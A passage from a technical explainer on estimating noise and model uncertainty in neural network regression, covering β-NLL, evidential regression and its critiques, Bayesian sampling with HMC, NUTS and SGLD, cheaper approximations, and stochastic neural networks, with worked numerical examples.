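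Early in training, however, the predicted variance mostly reflects what the network has not yet fitted. Suppose the typical error is 0.01 in one region and 0.3 in another, and the predicted standard deviation matches the error in each. The gradient on the predicted mean, which is the error divided by the variance, is 0.01/0.0001 = 100 in the first region and 0.3/0.09 = 3.3 in the second. The second region needs more correction but gets a thirtieth of the gradient. As the first region improves, its variance shrinks and its gradient grows, which makes the imbalance worse.

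In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022), Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a sine wave, y = 0.4 sin(2πx), with constant noise of 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. A network trained with the Gaussian likelihood still missed a large part of the wave after ten million. It first learned a nearly straight line and a variance large enough to cover the wave around it. A flat line through this wave leaves a typical error of about 0.28, so the band was nearly thirty times too wide there. Errors above and below the line cancelled, so training did little to bend the line. Once the network fit part of the wave, the examples from that part dominated the gradient. Seitzer and colleagues calculated that the likelihood's weighting was equivalent to drawing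 a point from the poorly fitted region with a probability of 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 under even sampling.

Their correction, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β), where β is a number between 0 and 1. The training software treats this factor as a constant, so the network can't lower its loss by changing the factor. The gradient for the mean becomes

(μ − y) / σ^(2 − 2β)

With β = 0 this is the ordinary likelihood, and with β = 1 the mean trains as it would on squared error. The two regions in the example show the difference:

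| β | Pull where the error is 0.01 | Pull where the error is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

With the factor, the best variance at a given input is still the average squared residual. On the x sin x test function from the previous section, every setting of β gave well-calibrated noise estimates within the training range, and the settings above 0 gave practically the same estimates as the ordinary likelihood. On the sine wave, training with β = 0.5 fitted the mean across a range of network sizes and learning rates where the ordinary likelihood mostly failed.

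Results on other data were more mixed. Seitzer and colleagues compared the methods on 12 standard regression datasets. β = 0.5 was statistically tied with the best method on seven datasets for accuracy of the mean and on five for log-likelihood, compared with five and three for the ordinary likelihood. It halved the root-mean-square error on the dataset of buildings' energy use, from 2.25 to 1.12, but raised it on the yacht data from 1.22 to 2.35. The gains were clearer in a simulated robot task where the network predicted how an object would move. The error fell by about 40%, and the log-likelihood rose from 18.7 to 24.7. In estimating depth from photographs, β = 0.5 gave a slightly better mean but a worse log-likelihood (−7.5 against −4.5), which shows that a more accurate mean doesn't guarantee better noise estimates.

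Another remedy is to have the network output μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). The gradient of the loss with respect to the first output is then μ − y, with no division by the variance. Bahl and colleagues tested this on their amplitudes. On data without noise, it predicted the mean less accurately than the other two losses they compared. With 5% noise added everywhere, it was about as accurate as the usual outputs. They suggest that the change may help only when the noise varies between inputs.

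### Fitting the mean first

Nix and Weigend had already proposed a simpler remedy, which Sluijterman and colleagues say later researchers often overlooked. Training starts with a warm-up that holds the variance constant and fits only the mean, so every residual has equal weight. By the time the network starts learning the variance, the residuals are mostly noise.

Sluijterman and colleagues explain the benefit of a warm-up with an example in which half of the data are normal around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and half are normal around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model fits a separate variance to each half but a single mean to both. The likelihood has two local optima, one with the mean near 2 and a large variance for the second half, and one with the mean near 5 and a large variance for the first. The optimum near 5 is better, but a search that starts near 2 stays there.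 If the variances are re-optimized for every value of the mean, the boundary between starting means that lead to each optimum is at about 3.4. Minimizing squared error gives a mean of 3.5, just on the side that leads to the better optimum. The margin is small, so a warm-up improves the odds of a good solution but doesn't guarantee one.

In *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, Bramlage and Curio (2025) give a general argument for fitting the mean first, by least squares, and then the variance around it, as classical statistics does. Fitting both together with a Gaussian likelihood is not a convex problem, so a search can get stuck. Each separate problem is convex if the variance is expressed as a logarithm. In a neural network, even the separate problems are not guaranteed to be convex, because the outputs depend on the weights in a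 complicated way.

On the sine wave, a warm-up let the network learn the mean, but the variance then overfitted slightly. Sluijterman and colleagues also tested the warm-up on seven benchmark datasets, combining it with separate regularization, in which the parts of the network that produce the mean and the variance have different penalties on large weights. A stronger penalty gives a smoother function, and the noise often varies more smoothly than the mean.

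| Root-mean-square error | Yacht | Energy | Boston housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up, equal penalties | 8.87 | 2.20 | 3.56 |
| No warm-up, separate penalties | 3.31 | 0.47 | 3.56 |
| Warm-up, equal penalties | 1.00 | 0.85 | 3.84 |
| Warm-up, separate penalties | 0.92 | 0.51 | 3.84 |

Both changes helped greatly on the yacht and energy data but made no clear difference on Boston house prices, where the standard errors are about 0.4 to 0.5. The best penalty for the variance was usually equal to the penalty for the mean or ten times larger, and never smaller. After the warm-up, fixing the mean worked about as well as continuing to train it alongside the variance. Training with the ordinary likelihood gave an error of 8.87 on the yacht data here but 1.22 in the tests by Seitzer and colleagues, so the rest of the training set-up can matter as much as the choice of loss.

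*Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties* (Yi and Bessa, 2025) first trains a mean network, then trains a separate variance network on its squared residuals. If the mean is right and the noise is normal with variance σ², each squared residual is σ² times the square of a standard normal draw. It then follows a gamma distribution with mean σ², which the paper uses as the likelihood. The standard deviation of a single squared residual is √2 σ², which is larger than the σ² it estimates. This is why learning the noise takes more data, or a smoother function, than learning the mean to the same relative accuracy.

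Fitting the mean first can also discard information needed to predict the variance. Jordahn and colleagues give the example y = ax₁ + bx₂²ε, in which the mean depends only on x₁ and the noise only on x₂. A network trained only to predict the mean does not need x₂, so its inner layers may lose it, and a variance output attached to the last layer then cannot use it. In their tests, a method that prevented the variance from influencing the shared layers kept the mean accurate but often had worse likelihoods than ordinary joint training. Separate networks, as in the original design, avoid this problem because the variance network receives x₂ directly. Predicting the variance from the earlier layers of a trained network can also help.

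The same experiments cast doubt on how common the neglect of hard examples is. Jordahn and colleagues generally didn't see it when they trained until the mean stopped improving on held-out data. On most targets, β-NLL gave only slightly more accurate means than the ordinary likelihood. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers stopped training when the held-out likelihood was best, which can be before the mean has converged. Early stopping doesn't explain the sine wave result, where ten million updates were not enough. Network size may be part of the explanation. Jordahn and colleagues studied networks large enough to fit every training point, and Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks tended to do better on the sine wave. For large networks, the collapse of the variance therefore appears to be a more serious failure than the neglect of hard examples, and neither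 β-NLL nor a warm-up prevents it.

### Noise that is not normal

As the unlabelled thermometers showed, a perfect mean and variance still give the wrong band if the noise has another shape. A mixture density network, which Christopher Bishop introduced in 1994, outputs several normal distributions and a weight for each:

p(y | x) = Σₖ ωₖ(x) N(y; μₖ(x), σₖ²(x))

K components take 3K outputs, and the weights ωₖ are positive and add up to 1. The loss is −log p(y | x), which reduces to the Gaussian loss when K = 1. Two components, one for each instrument, can represent the pooled thermometer readings exactly.

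The added flexibility lets one component centre on a single training outcome and shrink its variance towards zero while the others cover the rest of the data, which makes the loss fall without limit. The user also has to choose the number of components, K. Bahl and colleagues trained their amplitude networks with two components and concluded from the learned weights that one was enough. The remaining errors therefore came from the networks' limited ability to fit the mean, not from the assumption of normal noise.

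Quantile regression, which the economists Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, assumes no shape at all. The network outputs the limits of the band directly. For a limit q that should have a share τ of outcomes below it, the loss is

ρ(y, q) = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

As with the interval score, the expected loss is lowest where the gain and the cost of moving the limit slightly are equal. If F(q) is the probability of an outcome below q, that happens when

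τ(1 − F(q)) = (1 − τ)F(q)

which gives F(q) = τ. A 95% band uses τ = 0.025 for the lower limit and τ = 0.975 for the upper one. Adding the two losses and multiplying by 40 gives exactly the interval score from the previous section, so a network trained this way minimizes a score that the true noise band wins.

This freedom makes quantile regression less precise. If the noise really is normal, estimating the upper limit directly takes about 2.4 times as much data as calculating it from an estimated mean and standard deviation for the same precision, because only 1 outcome in 40 lies beyond the limit. Separately learned limits can also cross, which gives the band a negative width. The method does not prevent overfitting either. A network flexible enough to fit every training outcome exactly can reach zero loss by placing both limits on each outcome, which leaves the band with no width.

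A third option is to use a loss based on Student's t-distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails. In the 12-dataset comparison by Seitzer and colleagues, this loss tied for the best log-likelihood on ten datasets, while β-NLL with β = 0.5 did so on five. They suggest that this is due more to uncertainty about the size of the noise than to its shape. If the variance is uncertain, averaging normal distributions over its possible values gives heavier tails, and for a suitable distribution of variances the result is exactly Student's t.

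### A distribution over the noise parameters

Evidential regression builds on that fact. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, have the network output a probability distribution over the mean and the noise variance, so that one network gives both the noise and the model uncertainty in a single pass. The distribution has four parameters, γ, ν, α and β (unrelated to the β in β-NLL). The variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β, and, given σ², the mean is normal around γ with variance σ²/ν. The outputs are then

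- prediction: γ
- noise variance: β/(α − 1)
- model variance: β/(ν(α − 1))

The model variance is the noise variance divided by ν, just as the variance of an average of n observations is σ²/n. We can therefore read ν as the number of observations behind the prediction, although it is an output of the network rather than an actual count.

Averaging over the possible means and variances gives a Student's t-distribution for the outcome, centred on γ, with 2α degrees of freedom and a squared scale of β(1 + ν)/(να). Training minimizes its negative log-likelihood plus a penalty, λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), which discourages a high ν or α where the prediction is wrong. On nine benchmark datasets, the method had the best likelihood, or statistically tied for the best, when compared with dropout and an ensemble of five networks.

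A good likelihood, however, can't show that the division between noise and model uncertainty is right. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, object that the data don't determine it at all. A Student's t-distribution has three parameters (centre, scale and degrees of freedom), and the network has four outputs. Raising ν and adjusting β so that β(1 + ν)/ν stays constant leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged. In these three settings, α is 3 and β(1 + ν)/ν is 0.08:

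| ν | β | Noise (standard deviation) | Model uncertainty (standard deviation) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.0792 | 0.199 | 0.020 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.200 |
| 1/9 | 0.0080 | 0.063 | 0.190 | 0.200 |

All three assign the same probability to any given outcome, so no amount of data can favour one of them over another, even though noise makes up 99% of the variance in the first and 10% in the last. In general, the noise share is ν/(1 + ν).

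A smaller ν always lowers the penalty, whatever the true noise, and β can adjust so that the likelihood doesn't get worse. The total loss therefore keeps improving as ν and the noise output approach zero. In practice, training stops before they get there. Meinert and colleagues found that the final ν depended mainly on the size of the errors in the first passes through the data, so it reflects how quickly the network learned each region.

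Meinert and colleagues repeated the original test, y = x³ plus noise with a standard deviation of 3, using 1,000 examples and 50 separately trained networks. Amini and colleagues had reported that the method captured this noise accurately. In the repeat, the noise output peaked at about 0.7, while the scale of the t-distribution was close to the correct 3. Meinert and colleagues also reported an α of about 2. Together, these values imply a ν near 0.03, as if each prediction were based on about a thirtieth of an observation.

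Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that the problem goes beyond this loss. Without a penalty, the regression version has no unique best solution. A penalty can select one, but it then constrains the model uncertainty, and the engineer sets how tightly by choosing λ. To check the result, they retrained an ordinary classifier on 100 fresh datasets and measured how much its predictions varied. The evidential networks' model uncertainty differed substantially from this variation, and changing λ over several orders of magnitude did not bring the two much closer.

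*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) traces the difficulty to the data. Observed outcomes can test a forecast of outcomes, but they don't directly test a distribution over forecasts, and no strictly proper loss for such a distribution seems to exist. Evidential training can also stall in much the same way as training a mean-variance network. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) shows that the gradient falls to zero for examples with very high predicted uncertainty, and adds a further penalty so that the network keeps learning from them.

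One reply to the objection, proposed by Meinert and colleagues, is to read the scale of the t-distribution as the noise and 1/√ν as a relative signal of model uncertainty. This gives about the right noise in the cubic test, but the scale also grows where the network fits badly, as the variance of a mean-variance network does. They recommend treating the method as a heuristic, which can still help flag inputs that need a human decision.

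Another response is to remove the surplus parameter. Bahl and colleagues did this by setting 2α = ν, so that the three parameters of the t-distribution determine all four outputs. The resulting noise estimates were well calibrated on their amplitudes. They then added noise only to collisions within a narrow range of energies. When the added noise was 1% or 10% of the amplitude, the network recovered the size of the noise and the boundaries of the range, but at 0.1% it blurred the sharp boundaries. When the range was narrower, the network found the boundaries but had trouble estimating the size of the noise. The version with the original penalty did significantly worse.

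The constraint makes the answer unique by tying the share of variance counted as noise to the heaviness of the tails. This works well when the noise is normal, because the best-fitting α is then very large, which makes ν large too, so nearly all of the variance counts as noise. But if the noise itself follows a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, the best fit has α = 2 and ν = 4, and the network attributes a fifth of the variance to model uncertainty no matter how much data it has. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also warns that the model uncertainty from evidential methods in general may not vanish even with infinite data.

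## How is a Bayesian neural network trained?

The posterior distribution over a Bayesian network's weights depends on the data and on two choices by the engineer. One is the prior p(w), a distribution over the weights w before any data, usually normal with mean zero and variance α² for every weight. The other is the likelihood p(D | w), the probability of the training data D under given weights. Bayes' rule multiplies them:

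p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

For a regression network f(x; w) with normal noise of variance σ², taking the negative logarithm gives

−log p(w | D) = Σᵢ [½ log σ² + (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))² / (2σ²)] + Σⱼ wⱼ² / (2α²) + constant

The first sum is the Gaussian loss from the previous section, and the second is a penalty on large weights, which many engineers also use in ordinary training, where it is called weight decay. Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimize the total, while Bayesian training uses the whole function to assign a probability density to every setting of the weights. Weights whose total is 1 above the minimum still have 37% of the peak density.

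### Three ways to treat the noise

The simplest option is to fix the noise standard deviation σ in advance. If the user sets it to 0.4 and the true value is 0.2, the noise part of the 95% band stays at ±0.784 no matter how much data is added. *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as the limitation of constant noise and instead has the network learn a noise level that varies with the input. However, a constant σ can also be learned from the data.

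*Bayesian neural networks via MCMC* (Chandra and Simmons, 2023) treats the noise variance as an unknown and samples it together with the weights. The variance has an inverse-gamma prior, which allows only positive values, and the sampler updates the logarithm of the variance. The posterior then includes uncertainty about the noise level as well as about f. If f were known exactly, averaging over the possible variances under this prior would give a Student's t-distribution for new outcomes. Its 95% band would be 14% wider than the normal formula's with 10 observations, and 1% wider with 100.

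Averaging over the weights can also correct the noise estimate itself. In the earlier linear regression with 50 coefficients and 100 examples, the best fit put the noise standard deviation at about 0.14 instead of 0.2. A Bayesian analysis averages the likelihood over all values of the coefficients. With a flat prior on them, the result is

p(D | σ²) ∝ σ^−(n − p) exp(−RSS / (2σ²))

where n is the number of examples, p the number of coefficients, and RSS the sum of squared residuals at the best fit. This peaks at σ² = RSS/(n − p), whereas the likelihood of the best fit alone peaks at RSS/n. Since RSS averages (n − p) times the true variance, the Bayesian peak is right on average. With 100 coefficients the formula no longer depends on σ² at all, so the posterior for the noise is just its prior. Neural networks aren't linear, and their priors aren't flat, so the correction won't be this clean.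 Still, it's a reason to expect that Bayesian training might improve the noise band as well as add model uncertainty.

The third option gives the network a second output, the noise standard deviation σ(x; w), so that the noise is a learned function of the input. This is a mean-variance network with a posterior over its weights. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used this form on five standard regression datasets, with one hidden layer of 50 units. A Bayesian network with this second output can represent noise that varies with the input. *Heteroscedastic Neural Surrogate Modeling for Robust and Rapid Bayesian Inference* (2026) states that Bayesian networks do not capture such noise, but this is true only of those with a constant-noise likelihood.

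In all three cases, the noise part of the predictive band comes from the likelihood. The posterior over the weights adds model uncertainty and determines which noise levels remain plausible, but it can't produce a noise pattern that the likelihood rules out. For example, if the model assumes constant noise, even a perfect sampler gives a constant noise level when the real noise triples from one end of the data to the other.

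### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A neural network's posterior has a normalizing constant that can't be calculated directly, because it is an integral over all the weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) uses only the ratio of the posterior density at two points, so the constant cancels. The oldest version, random-walk Metropolis, adds a small random change to the current weights. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior density, and accepts a change that lowers it with probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. The user discards the samples from an initial warm-up period, when the chain still depends on its starting point. After that, a chain that runs long enough visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

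Random changes work poorly with many weights, because nearly all large ones make the fit worse and small ones take a long time to get anywhere. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient to make long moves that the sampler will still accept. Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth introduced it in 1987 for simulations in particle physics, and Radford Neal later applied it to neural networks. The account by Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares the weights to the position of a frictionless puck sliding over a surface. The height of the surface is

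U(w) = −log [p(D | w) p(w)]

so good weights lie in the valleys. One iteration has three parts:

1. Draw a random momentum r for every weight from a standard normal distribution.
2. Simulate the puck's motion for L steps of size ε. Each step changes the momentum by −(ε/2)∇U(w), moves the weights by εr, and changes the momentum again by −(ε/2)∇U(w) at the new position.
3. Compute the total energy H = U(w) + ½Σr² at the start and the end. Accept the final weights with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). After a rejection, keep the old weights and count them again.

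For a single weight with a standard normal posterior, U = w²/2 and the gradient is w. If the weight starts at w = 1 with a momentum of 0.5 and the step size is 0.3, the first half-step reduces the momentum to 0.35, the weight moves to 1.105, and the second half-step reduces the momentum to 0.184. U rises from 0.500 to 0.611, but the energy of motion falls by almost the same amount, so H only rises from 0.6250 to 0.6275 and the acceptance probability is 99.8%. Random-walk Metropolis would accept the same move with a probability of 90%.

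Simulating the motion exactly would keep H constant, so the sampler would accept every proposal. The finite step size introduces a small error, and the accept-or-reject step corrects for it. Drawing fresh momentum at each iteration is also necessary. Without it, the puck could never climb higher than its initial energy allowed, and the chain would miss the less probable weights in the tails of the posterior.

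Neal illustrates the long moves with two variables whose correlation of 0.95 makes the valley long and narrow. A path of 25 steps of size 0.25 runs from one end of the valley to the other and turns back. H is 0.41 higher at the end, which gives an acceptance probability of 0.66. With steps above about 0.45, the error grows without limit. In a second test, with a correlation of 0.98, HMC took 20 steps of 0.18 per proposal and rejected 9% of the proposals. A random walk with changes of the same size rejected 37% and moved a much shorter distance, because 20 steps of 0.18 add up to 3.6 in a constant direction but typically to about 0.8 in random directions.

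The user has to choose the step size and the number of steps. Izmailov and colleagues suggest a path length of πα/2, where α is the prior standard deviation. In a normal distribution with standard deviation α in every direction, a path of this length swaps position and momentum exactly, so each draw is independent of the last. For an image classifier with α² = 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, this comes to 70,248 steps per draw, each requiring a gradient over the whole training set. Larger steps would require fewer gradients per draw, but the average acceptance probability fell from 72% at this step size to 22% with steps ten times as large.

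### What the No-U-Turn Sampler automates

Hoffman and Gelman (2014), in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, remove both choices. The sampler, known as NUTS, continues a path until it starts to double back. The test is the sign of

(w − w₀) · r

where w₀ is the starting point. This product is the rate at which half the squared distance from the start is growing. When it turns negative, further steps would bring the weights back towards where they began.

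Stopping at that moment would bias the sampler, because a path run in reverse from the end point might have stopped somewhere else. NUTS therefore extends the path forwards or backwards at random, by one step, then two, then four, and so on. It stops when the two ends of the path, or of certain sections of it, start to approach each other. It then picks the next weights at random from the points along the path, under rules that preserve the correct distribution. During warm-up, a separate procedure adjusts the step size until the average acceptance rate is close to a target.

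Hoffman and Gelman found NUTS at least as efficient as a well-tuned HMC sampler. They also state that the computation needed for an independent draw with D unknowns grows roughly as D^(5/4) for HMC and D² for a random walk. Going from 100 weights to 10,000 would therefore multiply the computation by about 300 for HMC and 10,000 for the random walk. NUTS automates only the sampler's settings, so the user still has to choose the prior, the network and the noise model.

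NUTS also uses a varying number of gradient evaluations per draw, which makes its running time hard to predict. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) replaces NUTS with a related sampler that uses a fixed number, and starts each chain from a member of a deep ensemble. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) describes running several chains in parallel, each started from a trained network, as a recent response to posteriors with many separate peaks.

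### Langevin sampling with small batches

Ordinary training computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, but exact MCMC needs the whole dataset at every step. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, adapted MCMC to small batches. Their starting point, Langevin dynamics, is equivalent to HMC with a single step per iteration. Substituting the first half-step for momentum into the move of the weights gives

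w_new = w − (ε²/2)∇U(w) + εr

which is an ordinary training step plus random noise. Renaming ε² as the step size δ, and estimating the gradient from a batch of n out of N examples, gives their update:

w_new = w + (δ/2) [∇log p(w) + (N/n) Σ ∇log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)] + η

Here η is normal noise with variance δ, and the sum runs over the batch. The factor N/n scales that sum up to the full dataset. The noise keeps the weights from settling near the best fit, so they keep moving across the whole posterior.

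The batch also adds unwanted randomness. If the batch gradient has variance V, it adds variance (δ/2)²V to each step, while the deliberate noise adds δ. For V = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the batch's contribution is 2.5 times as large as that of the deliberate noise. At δ = 0.0001, it is one fortieth as large. The update therefore approaches true Langevin dynamics as the step size shrinks towards zero. The rejection rate also approaches zero, so Welling and Teh drop the accept-or-reject step, which would need the whole dataset.

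The method is exact only in that limit, and small steps make the chain slow. In practice, users often stop shrinking the step size at some point and accept the remaining error. The earlier example of 100 observations shows its size, because the mean is the only unknown and the chain's long-run spread has an exact formula. With batches of 10, it gives:

| Step size δ | Steps to forget the previous position | Credible band | Predictive band |
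|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | about 2 | ±0.085 | ±0.401 |
| 0.0001 | about 8 | ±0.052 | ±0.395 |
| 0.00001 | about 80 | ±0.041 | ±0.394 |
| Exact posterior | – | ±0.039 | ±0.394 |

The largest step size more than doubles the width of the credible band but widens the predictive band by less than 2%, because noise accounts for nearly all of the predictive band's width. An inexact sampler can therefore still give a good predictive band when data are plentiful and the noise level is right. Sampling error affects the predictive band more where data are sparse, or where the sampler also has to estimate the noise level.

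Small batches are a bigger problem in HMC because the error accumulates along the path. *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Chen et al., 2014) reports that the obvious small-batch version can be arbitrarily bad, and describes a friction term that offsets the extra randomness. Chandra and Simmons stay closer to exact sampling by using Langevin steps only as proposals, which they accept or reject by the usual rule. Half of their proposals are plain random changes, which save computing time because they need no gradient.

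### From samples to a band

The sampler's output is a list of weight settings, each of which is a complete network. To build a predictive band at an input x:

1. Draw one setting w from the list.
2. Run the network to get f(x; w) and the noise level σ(x; w), or use the σ that belongs to that draw if the noise is constant.
3. Add noise from the likelihood: y = f(x; w) + σ(x; w)z, where z is a standard normal draw.
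4. Repeat many times, and take the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the simulated values of y.

Leaving out the third step gives a credible band, and a reader could not detect the omission from the chart. Chandra and Simmons guard against this mistake in their code by storing f(x) and f(x) plus error in separate arrays. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) leaves the noise out on purpose, stating that it focuses on model uncertainty. However, it also calls the spread of the sampled outputs "predictive uncertainty", a term that usually includes the noise.

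The band's limits are random because they are estimated from random draws. If the predictive distribution is normal, each limit has a standard error of about 14% of the band's half-width with 100 draws and 1.4% with 10,000. Drawing noise takes almost no computation compared with running a network, so it makes sense to add many noise draws to each sampled network's prediction.

*Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead calculates the variance directly from the identity in the first section. *Bayesian neural network correction of RANS turbulence models with uncertainty quantification* (2026) makes 100 draws and also reports how much the noise level varies between them.

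Each draw must keep all of a network's weights together. In their tutorial code, Chandra and Simmons summarize the samples by a mean and standard deviation for each weight, then generate new weights independently from normal distributions, which discards the correlations between weights. Their toy dataset has 100 points around a straight line between x = 0 and x = 1, with noise of 0.5. Among the lines that fit these points, a steeper slope goes with a lower intercept, so drawing the two independently doubles the width of the credible band at x = 1, though it widens the predictive band by only about 5%. Neural networks are more vulnerable to this error because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged, so the average of two equally good sets of weights can be a poor network.

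### Cheaper substitutes

*Variational inference* replaces sampling with optimization. The usual version gives each weight its own normal distribution, independent of the others, and adjusts the means and standard deviations to maximize

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p)

where q is the fitted distribution, p is the prior, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The first term rewards fit and the second keeps q close to the prior. The objective contains the likelihood, so the standard form does include a noise term, provided that the user adds it when making predictions. The spread of the sampled networks represents model uncertainty, but the assumption of independence distorts it. In Neal's example of two variables with a correlation of 0.95, the best independent approximation gives each variable only 31% of its true standard deviation (the factor is √(1 − 0.95²)). Ries and colleagues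 put the contrast with MCMC in terms of resources: more data improve the variational approximation, while more computing time improves MCMC.

*Monte Carlo dropout* builds on dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random set of units at each step. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed doing the same at prediction time, running the network many times, and treating the results as draws from an approximate posterior. *Multi-Objective Optimization Under Uncertainty of Part Quality in Fused Filament Fabrication* (2026), a study of 3D printing, describes MCMC as too computationally demanding for deep networks and dropout as an efficient alternative. The original formula adds a constant noise variance, which the spread of the repeated runs doesn't include. That spread also doesn't necessarily shrink with more data. Suppose a model has a single unit, switched off 10%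 of the time, and has to predict a constant. Training on squared error makes the output equal the average outcome when the unit is on, and the output is zero when the unit is off. The standard deviation of the output is then 0.3 times the average outcome, whether there are ten observations or ten million. This effect is weaker in large networks, but Chandra and Simmons object to the Bayesian reading more generally, because they say the prior is unknown and the theory has little rigour.

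A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starts. The spread of their means shows how much the starting point affects the result, which is often a useful measure of model uncertainty but isn't one by definition. In a linear regression with a single best solution, every member would reach the same answer, so the spread would be zero even with few examples. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2017, used mean-variance networks as members, so their version includes input-dependent noise. Many later users train the members on squared error alone, which leaves the noise out. On classification tasks, Izmailov and colleagues found that the predictions of deep ensembles were closer to those of HMC than the predictions of standard variational inference were, and about as close as those of stochastic gradient Langevin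 dynamics.

The *bootstrap* trains each network on a new dataset of the original size, drawn at random with replacement from the original examples. On average, each new dataset contains about 63% of the distinct examples. The spread of the networks estimates how much f would change if someone collected the data again. For the mean of 100 observations with noise of 0.2, the bootstrap gives about ±0.039, the same as the credible band. Networks also differ because of their random starts, so their spread is usually a little wider than resampling alone would produce. The basic method has no noise term. The analyst can estimate one from the squared errors on examples that a network didn't see during training, though these also include the network's own error.

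## Does a network with noise in its layers track the data's noise better?

A stochastic neural network (SNN) adds random numbers to its calculations at every layer and learns how large they should be. Unlike a Bayesian neural network (BNN), it has a single value for each weight, so its outputs vary between runs only because of the added noise. Archibald, Bao and colleagues (2020) trained both on data with known noise in *A Backward SDE Method for Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning*, using MCMC for the BNN. In their plots, the SNN's 95% band lay close to the true noise band and the BNN's did not. However, the plots are weaker evidence than they look, and the loss the paper gives for the SNN is lowest when the network adds no noise.

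### How the layers work

Each layer of the SNN computes

X_(n+1) = X_n + hF(X_n, θ_n) + √h σ_n ω_n

X_n holds the values of the neurons at layer n, θ_n the layer's weights, and ω_n fresh draws from a standard normal distribution. F, called the drift, is the usual neural network layer calculation. σ_n, called the diffusion, sets the size of the noise, and training adjusts it along with the weights. The step size h is 1 in all the experiments. With σ_n = 0, the network is an ordinary residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. With nonzero σ_n, many layers and a small h, the network approaches a stochastic differential equation (SDE), the standard description of a quantity that changes through both drift and random noise.

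The σ_n are the same for every input, but the noise in the output can depend on the input, because later layers can stretch or shrink the noise from earlier ones by different amounts for different inputs. Suppose the neurons hold the logarithm of the average outcome f, one layer adds noise of 0.05ω, and the remaining layers take the exponential. The output is then f·e^(0.05ω), or about f(1 + 0.05ω), so the noise is about 5% of the average outcome for every input.

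### Training as a control problem

Control theory studies how to steer a moving system towards a target while keeping a chosen quantity as small as possible. Archibald and colleagues treat the layer number as time, the neurons as the system, and the weights and noise sizes as the controls. They choose the controls to minimize the expected size of the difference between the network's output and the training outcome.

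A result called the stochastic maximum principle gives the gradient of this cost in terms of two quantities, Y and Z, which run backwards from the output layer. Y_n measures how the cost responds to the neurons at layer n, and Z_n how it responds to the noise added there. Calculating them exactly would mean averaging over a large number of noise paths for every example. The method uses a single path instead:

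1. Pick one training example at random, draw one set of ω_n, and run the network forwards.
2. Set Y_N at the output layer to the derivative of the loss with respect to the output.
3. Work backwards through the layers with Y_n = Y_(n+1) + hF_x(X_(n+1), θ_(n+1))Y_(n+1) and Z_n = Y_(n+1)ω_n/√h, where F_x is the slope of the drift with respect to the neurons.
4. Subtract ηF_θ(X_n, θ_n)Y_n from the weights and ηZ_n from the noise sizes, where F_θ is the slope with respect to the weights and η is the learning rate.

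One path gives a very rough gradient, but the errors tend to average out over many steps, as they do in ordinary training with small batches.

Once the ω_n have been drawn, the output of a network with a finite number of layers is an ordinary function of the weights and noise sizes, so the standard chain rule applies. The paper motivates its procedure by stating that this rule does not apply to stochastic integrals. The chain rule gives almost the same formulas as the procedure, which takes some of the slopes one layer later. This difference vanishes as h approaches zero but need not be small at h = 1. The training is therefore close to ordinary backpropagation, and what the network can learn about the noise depends on the loss.

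### The comparison with MCMC

The first of three tests is classification. A circle separates two classes of points in a square, and its radius varies randomly around 0.5 from point to point, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The other two tests are regressions with one input x between 0 and 1. In one, the average outcome is 2 + (1 + x)³ and the noise is constant at 0.2. In the other, the average outcome is 1 + tan(1.3x) and the noise is 5% of that average, so it rises from 0.05 at x = 0 to 0.23 at x = 1.

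| Test | Network size | MCMC steps (BNN) | Gradient steps (SNN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy circle | 2 neurons, 8 layers | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Cubic, constant noise | 3 neurons, 8 layers | 20,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Tangent, proportional noise | 3 neurons, 12 layers | 20,000,000 | 200,000 |

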